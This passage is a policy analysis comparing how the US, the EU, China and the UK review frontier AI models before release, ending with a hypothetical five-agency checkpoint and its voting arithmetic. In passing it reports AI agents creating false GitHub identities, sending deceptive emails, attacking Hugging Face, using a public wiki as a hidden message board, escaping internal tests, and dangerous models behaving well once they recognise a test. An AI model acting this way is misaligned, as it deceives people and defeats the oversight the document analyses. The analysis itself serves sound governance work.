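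An earlier draft, which leaked in May, gave the government 90 days and didn't include a role for the Commerce Department. The shorter period of 30 days hurts developers much less. At the pace METR reported in November, the length of task that the best public models can complete grows by about 77% in 90 days but only 21% in 30, so a company that waited 90 days would release its model against much stronger competitors. But agencies now have only a third as long to test a model and warn the owners of vulnerable systems.

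Because warnings only help if someone repairs the flaws, the order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. But the order depends on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in 2027.

### The testing channel at Commerce

The Commerce Department was testing frontier models before the order. In August 2024, its AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release. The agreements did not require the results to be public and did not include other frontier developers.

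That November, the institute set up a taskforce to test AI for risks to national security. Its members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security (including CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. They planned to share experts and equipment, develop new tests and assess risks together, in areas from nuclear and biological security to cyberattacks. The institute chaired the taskforce and the NSA contributed expertise. The 2026 order reversed these roles, with the NSA making the main decision and Commerce advising.

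The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and continued its testing. In May 2026, many of the other leading laboratories agreed to let the center test their models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon': White House calls on Meta* that Meta had not joined the government's voluntary reviews by late June and that the White House was pressing it to do so.

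| | Commerce testing centre | Review under the order | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Several agencies, with the NSA director deciding which models are covered | The Bureau of Industry and Security, also part of Commerce |
| Main concern | National security risks, including biology and chemistry as well as hacking | Hacking | Foreign access to sensitive technology |
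| Basis | Agreements with companies | A voluntary framework | Legislation |
| Power to stop a release | None | None on paper | Yes |

It would make sense for Commerce to run the tests that need no secret information and for the NSA to run those that do, but the order does not require this. It also does not specify whether the NSA has to use Commerce's results, so a developer could go through similar hacking tests twice in the same month.

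Some critics would have kept the whole review at Commerce. The James Madison Institute favours a suggestion by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that companies share models with important new abilities a few weeks before release. Commerce could then warn other agencies through existing channels, without new legal powers. This would be simpler, but the centre at Commerce may know less than the NSA about which flaws foreign hackers are already using.

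Commerce has only an advisory role in the order's review, but it holds the only power the government has used to take a frontier model off the market. It restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, apparently because Amazon had reported a way around the models' safeguards, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. There had been no formal test or agreed threshold. The government could therefore clear a model through one channel and stop it through another on different evidence.

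### The unpublished framework

A White House official told Axios that the agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. The Axios article, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies agreed to the arrangement.

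The White House did not publish the framework. The order makes the cyber test classified but not the framework, so the White House chose to withhold it. The official said that information being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone. In *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) found it unclear whether the administration was protecting national security or avoiding outside comment. Conner noted that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

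Nolan's sources and other press reports reveal part of the content, which leaves gaps in all five parts of the checkpoint.

| Part | What is known | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model is closed, has state-of-the-art abilities and presents a national security risk | How officials define "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" |
| Evidence | The government gets access to a nearly finished model | Whether the model's safeguards are switched off for testing |
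| Assessor | Officials from several parts of the administration | Who settles disagreements among them |
| Decision rule | The NSA director decides whether the model is covered | How long this takes and how a developer can object |
| Consequence | The government has up to 30 days, then trusted partners get the model | What happens if the review finds a serious danger |

Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers who knew the exact test questions could train a model to fail them, and a list of the abilities that worry the NSA might help foreign hackers. But neither reason justifies keeping the procedure secret, including who decides, by when, and how a company can object. The White House could publish the procedure and keep the questions secret, as examination boards do.

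Officials reportedly asked for models that were as close as possible to launch. Testing a model late gives a better picture of the finished product, but the company's staff may have been using the model for months by then. The reported security rules might reduce this problem during the review, because submitted models would stay in high-security environments that log all access, and the company's employees would have limited access.

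Nolan reads this as a possible limit on a developer's use of its own model, though it might apply only to the copy under review. If it did stop the developer from using the model, the effect on research could be modest. If a 90-day wait like the one Amodei proposes would delay research by 30 days, a 30-day limit would delay it by about ten days.

### Smaller developers and open weights

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. This spares their developers a delay, which could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. However, some of these developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Others do not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

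Smaller companies also object to how the government wrote the rules. Forlini reports that several of them attended the August meeting, but one of Nolan's sources said only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework itself. If the largest companies helped design the process, they could prepare for it months before a smaller competitor learned what it required.

Excluding open-weight models is hard to justify on security grounds, because a developer cannot withdraw weights that people have downloaded. The exclusion also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry American officials. A voluntary American review would probably not have covered those anyway, but it could have covered models from American companies that publish their weights.

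### How voluntary the review is

The government began reviewing releases before the framework existed. On June 26, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, after the government asked it to delay the general launch. It also told the government who the partners were. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider release, and OpenAI made the model generally available on July 9. That month, Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model, 3.5 Flash Cyber.

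*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI had Anthropic's experience in mind when it cooperated. The Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic's models two weeks earlier. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's rules.

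OpenAI may have cooperated for its own reasons, such as getting more time to fix problems or keeping a good relationship with an important customer. But the order leaves agencies' existing powers intact, so the threat of export controls remains even though section 3 contains no penalty. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

The Congressional Research Service raises the opposite concern, that developers might decline to take part or that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow. Both problems can exist at once, because a company that depends on federal contracts may feel unable to refuse the review, while one with little to lose can ignore it. A law could fix both by making the review compulsory above a stated threshold and limiting what officials may do with the results. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch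 restrict models temporarily, but with public disclosure and access to the courts.

### The NSA's double role

Under the order, the NSA director helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this means no outsider has the expertise and access to catch mistakes. Poor supporting software undermined Booz Allen's ranking of Claude Sonnet 5. If the NSA tested a model with similarly poor software, the model might wrongly fall below the threshold, and the public would not know that anyone had tested it.

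There is a good case for giving the NSA the main role, because it has specialists in attack and defence and already handles secrets about both. The officials it must consult could also question a weak result, but they all work for the same administration, and none can overrule the director. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it may want to keep a newly discovered software flaw secret while CISA wants the software's maker to fix it. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency where outsiders can question it.

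Liu's remedy would keep the final decision with the government but add outside assessors. The Defense Department would choose qualified federally funded research and development centres for this role, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or a centre run by the non-profit MITRE. These centres are independent organisations that do long-term research for a government agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* counts 42 of them, sponsored by 12 agencies.

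Liu compares the arrangement to FedRAMP, the government's programme for checking cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service before officials authorise it. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Adding an assessor would still take time. If the centre needed ten days to repeat the most important tests after the NSA finished, that would use a third of the 30-day period. The two could avoid most of this delay by testing at the same time.

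A centre that gives a second opinion on a model needs to be independent of the NSA as well as the developer. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so a centre that relied on Defense contracts might hesitate to contradict it. A centre with a different sponsor, such as the Energy Department, would have less reason to hesitate. The Federation has separately proposed a new centre at Commerce, in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, which would evaluate models and could provide that second opinion.

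### Who gets early access

A bank that receives a model two weeks early as a trusted partner can look for flaws in its own systems before criminals have the same tool. A software company could use the time to get ahead of its competitors. The order does not define who qualifies as a trusted partner, and the government has not published a list.

The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could favour its friends. In its hypothetical example, the Republican National Committee gets a new model before an election and the Democratic National Committee does not. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders could not easily detect it if it did.

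Liu wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, after consulting the NSA and CISA. An electricity company might qualify because many people depend on its network and it has staff who can use the model safely. The government could publish these criteria without naming the partners, so that attackers don't get a list of organisations that hold a powerful model. The criteria would also need to include small organisations, such as the rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities mentioned in the order, which often have the weakest defences and the fewest experts.

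### Risks other than hacking

The order's test measures only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. The August framework reportedly refers to "national security risk", which might be broader, but nobody outside the process knows how officials interpret the phrase.

A narrow test is easier to design and run in 30 days, and the Commerce centre can examine biological and chemical risks separately. But the order creates no equivalent of trusted partners for those risks. If Commerce found that a model could help design a toxin, for example, DNA suppliers would not be guaranteed time to improve their screening before the model's release.

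The review can also miss dangers that arise before a company prepares a release. A company can discover a weakness in cryptography with an internal model months before trusted partners are due to receive that model, or with a model it never intends to release. In December, the White House and the leading companies discussed recent discoveries about such weaknesses. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they considered the discoveries no "immediate and widespread threat".

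### The dispute over who tests first

American companies had also been giving new models to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) before release. In late September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop until the United States had finished its own tests. One explanation was that "they're American companies" (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). Another was that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026).

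Kommersant reports in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) that Anthropic then limited AISI's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

The security argument has some force, because every extra organisation with access is another place a model could leak from. But if British testers had to wait for the American review to finish, and it took its full 30 days, they could not start until trusted partners were due to receive the model. Anything they found would come too late to affect whether those partners received it.

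AISI's tests that summer show what a second team can add. Nolan reports that the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created false identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. The 19 actions were not separate discoveries, because they came from a few connected patterns of behaviour. They also show that testing carries risk, since AISI had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards.

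The White House reversed its request within about three weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing an October 11 Telegraph report, says American developers could again give Britain early access. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, a few days before OpenAI published its safety documentation. But the administration had announced no written rule, and on October 13 Conner still listed sharing with foreign governments among the framework's open questions. Companies therefore have little protection if the White House changes its mind again.

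### A new task force

On October 4, Trump announced another coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission helps lead it. Trump said it would coordinate federal work on AI but did not say what powers it would have (*Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, The News International, 2026).

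On December 3, the task force met with the six companies that had signed the White House Accord in September, and they agreed on the first deadlines for the companies' promises. By December 31, each company should form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

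These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its commitments, but the commitments are still voluntary. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). An auditor without security clearance could check whether a company follows its own controls, but not whether the NSA was right to leave one of the company's models out of the review.

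## Joint oversight in the European Union, China and the United Kingdom

The American review lets one intelligence agency decide which models to examine, but gives it no legal power to stop them. The European Union, China and the United Kingdom divide the work differently. A company launching a frontier model as a public chatbot in the European Union sends its evidence to a central office, which can act against the model after release. In China, the company needs to satisfy a provincial office and then a national one before launch. In the United Kingdom, it can choose whether to let government experts test the model.

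### The European Union before release

After notifying the Commission of its training compute, the developer deals mainly with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Act gives little detail on how to carry out the duties that follow, so most large developers use the code of practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed none of it. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

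Under the code, the developer takes four main steps:

1. Within four weeks of the notice, it adopts a safety framework that sets its risk limits and explains how it will decide whether to proceed. It then has five business days to send the framework to the AI Office.
2. It assesses at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control.
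3. It has qualified outsiders run their own evaluations. It can skip this if the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable.
4. It writes a model report with the test results, the safeguards and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office receives the report by the day of release, although the developer can get the same extension as for an updated report.

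No official has to read the report before the launch. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* emphasises that companies must evaluate advanced models before putting them on the EU market. But the developer chooses the outside evaluators and makes the final decision. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which several research and campaign groups object to this reliance on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results for itself. Virkkunen has promised more testing capacity, especially for cybersecurity, by 2027.

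### What the AI Office can demand

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the Commission's powers increase in three stages. The Commission can demand documents, then evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, and finally require safeguards or a recall. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

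The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, lets the Commission demand a model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that host it. Evaluators can also inspect and change the state of the system while they use the model. Their access can match or exceed that of the developer's own employees, and the Commission can make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. METR had to accept OpenAI's limits when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, but a Commission evaluator could challenge such limits with the threat of a fine.

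A developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and can see the supporting documents, with confidential parts removed. The Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious harm and it has made a preliminary finding that the developer broke the Act. If a model were dangerous but its developer had followed every rule, the Commission would have to use its general power to request a restriction or recall.

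The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers often. Soares reports that the office had 145 staff in July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. The office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). If the panel issues a formal alert about a model, the office has two weeks to decide whether to act, as Stieffatre notes in *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

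### Enforcement so far

By December 6, 2026, the Commission had not announced a fine, a recall or a formal investigation under these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 providers, mainly companies that were not already talking to the AI Office informally. The questions covered safety, security, copyright and transparency.

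The Commission took a tougher tone as more incidents became public. On September 5, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later, the Commission said OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when. Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks. Without the filing date, outsiders can't tell whether the company reported it in time. On September 11, a Commission spokesperson said it was "high time" for the companies to get their models under control, and mentioned the power to recall the models.

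*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October after judging the documents they had provided voluntarily to be insufficient. The office asked, among other things, how the companies contain their models. According to Uuk, by late November the Commission also wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which ones affected the EU and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

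The main legal question is whether the Act's research exemption covers models that escape from internal tests. If it does, the EU may have little power over some of the most dangerous incidents. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that such incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but lawyers have questioned this. The timing of the Hugging Face attack may help the Commission, because OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on July 9, two days before the company's agents began compromising Hugging Face. The exemption for pre-market testing may therefore protect the unreleased prototype better than it protects GPT-5.6 Sol.

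Companies also have political support against the EU. Soares reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger enforcement, argues that the first three to six months will set expectations for years, and four months had passed by early December.

### Where national authorities take over

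The AI Office supervises the model, while national authorities supervise most of the products built on it. If a French bank uses the model to decide who gets a loan, a French financial supervisor will normally check that system once the postponed rules for high-risk AI apply. A different authority would check a hospital product, and the data-protection regulator would handle a complaint about personal data. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers AI that the EU's institutions use.

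Suppose a bank's AI system rejects applicants unfairly, and the bank's supervisor suspects the underlying model. If the supervisor can't get the information it needs from the developer, it can ask the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. The supervisor doesn't need its own expertise in frontier models, and the developer doesn't face a separate demand from each of the EU's 27 countries. The division of responsibility is less clear when one company makes both the model and the product. Christoph wrote in May that planned amendments would give the AI Office sole authority over many such products, adding to its workload.

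This arrangement also depends on national governments, each of which had to name a single contact point for market supervision by August 2025. Only eight had told the Commission of one by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese news site Yicai. A company could therefore know where to send its model report but not which national office would supervise its product.

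### China's filing before launch

China requires a check before launch, and the tests focus on what a chatbot writes. In July 2023, seven agencies jointly issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, leads the system. The other six agencies cover economic planning, education, science, industry, policing and broadcasting. The measures took effect that August and apply to services for the public in mainland China, but not to a developer's internal use of its own model.

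A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing. This covers most public chatbots, so the company in the example would go through these steps:

1. The company assesses its model, or hires a laboratory to do so. It prepares a file with the assessment, the user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
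2. The CAC's provincial-level office, in this case Shanghai's, checks the file and tests the model. It can send the file back for corrections.
3. The national CAC reviews the case and issues a filing number if it is satisfied.
4. The company launches the service and displays the model's name and filing number.

A company that needs a filing number can't lawfully launch without one, so in practice the filing system is an approval regime rather than a notification requirement. The measures set no deadline for the decision, and applicants commonly wait several months.

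China's current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but companies use it to prepare their filings. It lists 31 risks in five groups, including content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. The standard uses three sets of questions to assess a model's answers.

| Set of questions | Minimum size | Minimum number tested | Result needed |
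|---|---|---|---|
| General test of the answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The third set stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question. The samples are also large enough to catch a model that falls slightly short. A model that answers acceptably 88% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of reaching the 90% line in a test of 1,000 questions.

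A model can still pass the standard with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, or after answering 15 of the 300 questions it should have refused. This may be tolerable for rude or biased answers, but not if one of the 15 contained usable instructions for a weapon. The standard also has no equivalent of AISI's simulated networks, so a model that is very good at hacking but gives safe answers in conversation could do well.

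The Chinese standard also covers training data. People must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. This test examines the content of a sample, whereas the EU's public summary of training content describes the sources in general terms.

The CAC reported that 302 services had completed the national filing by the end of 2024, including 238 that year. By March 31, 2025, the total was 346. A product that uses an already filed model through a programming interface normally only needs to register with the provincial office, and 105 had done so by the end of 2024. This shorter route lets the national office concentrate on new models while provincial offices handle the much more varied products built on them, but it relies on the first check of the model being good.

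China has added several rules since the original measures:

- **Labels:** since September 2025, services have had to mark AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's data. Four agencies issued this rule together.
- **Incident reports:** since November 2025, companies that run online networks have normally had four hours to report a fairly serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial office. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour.
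- **Cybersecurity Law:** amendments in force since January 2026 mention AI directly and call for stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision.
- **AI companions:** in December 2025, the CAC published draft rules that would require a security assessment for human-like companions with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

Filing also affects which models the government uses. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued with the economic planning agency, advise government departments to use only filed models for general tasks such as answering questions and drafting documents. This gives companies another reason to file. Departments can train their own models for specialised work, such as law enforcement. County governments should normally share the models that higher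 levels of government use. Sharing saves each county from choosing a model itself, but one faulty model could then affect many offices.

In September 2025, Chinese standards bodies also published a second version of their AI safety governance framework, which discusses the dangers of losing control of AI and of AI helping with weapons. The framework is voluntary, so it doesn't require chatbots to pass tests for these dangers. The filing applies to public services inside China, so it doesn't cover copies of Chinese open-weight models that people run elsewhere.

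### Britain's voluntary tests

In Britain, the company can give AISI its model before release. AISI's tests can be more demanding than anything in the Chinese standard, as its work on Zero Energy showed. But AISI issues no permit, and the company can launch without waiting for its results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and attracting skilled people despite paying less than the private sector. They also warn that it depends on the goodwill of the leading laboratories.

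After launch, existing regulators can act within their own fields. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data-protection law and can order a company to stop using personal data unlawfully. The Competition and Markets Authority protects consumers and competition. The Financial Conduct Authority supervises many of the firms that might use the model in finance, and Ofcom enforces online safety law, which covers some chatbots. These powers are binding, but none of these regulators can generally block a frontier model for being too good at hacking.

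The four UK regulators have cooperated through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum since 2021. They compare their approaches to AI and look for conflicts between their rules. For a year from April 2024, the forum also ran an advice service for companies whose questions involved more than one regulator. A company planning a financial chatbot, for example, could ask about personal data and financial promotions in one place. But the answers were informal, and each regulator kept its own powers.

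The forum can't receive a model's safety file or make decisions for its members. Neither AISI nor the medicines regulator, which oversees medical software, is a member. If AISI found that a model could bypass its safeguards and leak patients' records, it would have to contact each relevant authority separately. Each authority would then need a legal basis to act and might need more evidence from the developer.

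The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a similar criticism in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It identified ten gaps, including the lack of a power to stop a model and too few safeguards for irreversible releases. Among other measures, the committee suggested a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

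### The refusal of mandatory testing

On December 6, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release, mainly because he was concerned that Britain might lose access to the models. He also said that no single country could pass such a law alone, and that competition between the United States and China drives much of the race. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, adds that officials fear a new regulator could cause AISI to lose its early access to American models.

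Britain has less bargaining power than the EU. Its population is about 69 million, compared with the EU's roughly 450 million, so a company has less to lose by staying away. Losing the best models could also hurt British defenders who need them to find flaws in their own systems. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) notes that many British organisations get their AI through foreign companies' software and cloud services, so a rule on releases could affect several industries.

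However, Britain's voluntary arrangement has already failed to guarantee access. In September, the White House asked American companies to delay British tests, even though Britain had no law for it to object to. The EU's experience suggests that binding duties don't necessarily drive companies away. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code of practice, and Cornelißen reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5 in September. But this doesn't show that either company would accept the same terms from a smaller market.

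Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, argues that Parliament can still set conditions for AI sold in Britain. Reynolds and Byrne may agree on what the law could do and differ mainly on how companies would react. Parliament can't make an American company release its model in Britain, so its strongest threat is to keep the model out. Reynolds fears that companies might stay out anyway. A narrower law could, for example, require developers to submit the model report they already give the EU, which could lower that risk but would give Britain less control over the tests.

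The day before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for independent testing before release. Metreweli wanted this to become an established requirement, as safety checks are for aircraft and medicines, and to cover open-weight models. The speech compared AISI's £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion, which is 25,000 times as much. Britain wants to negotiate common safeguards during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has kept open the option of acting before those talks finish.

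### How the three systems compare

| Question | European Union | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the file? | The AI Office for the model, and national authorities for many products | The CAC's provincial office, then its national office | AISI, if the company agrees, and other regulators within their fields |
| Who can say no? | The Commission, usually after release | The CAC, before launch | Nobody before release on grounds of general danger |
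| How long does it take? | No wait before release and no fixed deadline for an investigation | No fixed deadline, but commonly several months | No legal wait, and only four days of testing for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| What becomes public? | A summary of the training data, and sometimes summaries of the framework and model report | The names and filing numbers of approved services, but not their full test results | The results that AISI chooses to publish, and regulators' enforcement decisions |

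The Chinese company list makes it easy to check whether a service has a filing number, but it doesn't show how close the service came to failing. The EU's model report contains more evidence about severe risks, but the public may never see most of it. AISI has no general duty to publish, yet its report on Zero Energy explained its methods and the conditions that made the task easier or harder, so outsiders can judge that test better than they can judge a filing number or a confidential model report.

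If AISI discovered a dangerous hacking ability a week before release, the British government could warn the owners of vulnerable networks and ask the company to wait, but it would have no special power to insist. In the European Union, the AI Office could use the finding to demand the company's own results and, if it found a breach in time, order emergency measures. In China, the CAC could withhold the filing number, but its standard questions would probably not have revealed the ability.

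## A joint checkpoint designed step by step

Suppose a developer has trained a general-purpose model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. It plans to offer the model as a hosted service and publish the weights a few months later. The model concerns five agencies, one each for cybersecurity, biological security, consumer protection, privacy and health. The checkpoint below illustrates how they could review the model together before release. No government has adopted it, and other choices would be reasonable at almost every step.

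### One trigger and one file

This design uses a single threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute, including post-training, because separate thresholds for each agency would give the developer five to check and dispute. The model is well above the threshold. To cover small distilled models, the lead agency can also require a model below the threshold to go through the checkpoint.

Officials can use that power only if they hear about the model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes confidential channels for people who work with AI providers and for companies that build on their models. These channels are for reporting breaches of the AI Act, but tips about a surprisingly capable small model could arrive in the same way.

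The developer submits one file at least 30 days before release. Its common part covers the training compute, intended uses, safeguards, raw test results and any incidents during internal use. Each agency can add a short annex of questions in its own field. The file also includes a digital fingerprint of the weights, so officials can later confirm that the developer released the version they tested.

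All five agencies get the file and access to the model on the same day. Agencies don't always get access this promptly. IFP, an American innovation policy think tank, reports that even CISA still had no access to Claude Mythos weeks after its release.

### A lead agency and assigned tests

The cyber agency leads because it already has secure computers and staff with security clearances. In this example, it is a civilian body that does not break into foreign networks. It tracks the deadlines and issues the decision, but it cannot overrule another agency on questions in that agency's field.

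A lead agency also needs a clear chain of command. The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has lacked one. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage it jointly. Six months later, the White House was planning to move three of the centre's senior staff to its own staff, and an official there spoke of coordination problems.

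ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre had no permanent director by November. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute its findings, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring it more attention and money. A law could reduce the risk of interference by specifying who the lead agency reports to and requiring it to record any outside instruction about a case.

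The agencies divide the tests by expertise.

| Agency | Main test | Version of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Attacks on simulated company networks | Safeguards off |
| Biological | Whether novices plan a dangerous procedure better with the model than with a search engine | Safeguards off |
| Consumer | Long conversations, including some from test accounts for teenagers | As customers will get it |
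| Privacy | Attempts to extract personal details from the training data | Both |
| Health | Recognising emergencies, calculating doses and refusing to guess | As customers will get it |

Each agency sees the others' results. If the health agency's testers come across advice on growing a pathogen, the biological agency can investigate it without starting a new case.

### How five agencies reach one decision

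Suppose each agency wrongly objects to 5% of safe models and catches 60% of dangerous ones, and their errors are independent. If any agency can veto a release, a model passes only when all five clear it:

safe models that pass = 0.95^5 ≈ 77.4%

dangerous models that pass = 0.4^5 ≈ 1.0%

The veto therefore holds 22.6% of safe models. If at least three of the five must object, the numbers change to:

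safe models held = 10 × 0.05^3 × 0.95^2 + 5 × 0.05^4 × 0.95 + 0.05^5 ≈ 0.1%

dangerous models that pass = 0.4^5 + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4^4 + 10 × 0.6^2 × 0.4^3 ≈ 32%

The last column of this table gives the results for a purely biological danger. Only the biological agency can recognise it, which it still does 60% of the time, while the other four agencies object at their usual false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Objections needed to hold a model | Safe models held | Dangerous models that pass | Models with a purely biological danger that pass |
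|---|---|---|---|
| One | 22.6% | 1.0% | 33% |
| Two | 2.3% | 8.7% | 88% |
| Three | 0.1% | 32% | 99% |

Requiring two objections is a poor compromise when only one agency has the relevant expertise. Under the majority rule, even if the biological agency were certain that a model was dangerous, it would still need two other agencies to object by mistake. Majority votes work well when everyone is judging the same question, but a privacy regulator's approval provides no evidence about pathogens.

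The veto's 1% is also too low if the agencies share their tests. In the extreme case, all five read the same test report and reach the same conclusion. Every voting rule then holds 5% of safe models and lets 40% of dangerous ones pass, as a single agency would.

Partial sharing does a lot of damage too. Suppose 20% of dangerous models recognise a shared test and behave well throughout. If each agency independently catches 75% of the rest, it still catches 60% overall. But the share of dangerous models that pass all five is:

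0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25^5 ≈ 20%

That is about 20 times as many as the calculation with independent errors predicts, although no agency has become worse at its job.

In this design, a single agency can delay a release, but only by raising an objection within its own field. Different people then run a second test with different methods. If this test confirms the danger, the lead agency holds the model as long as the expected harm avoided is greater than the losses caused by the delay.

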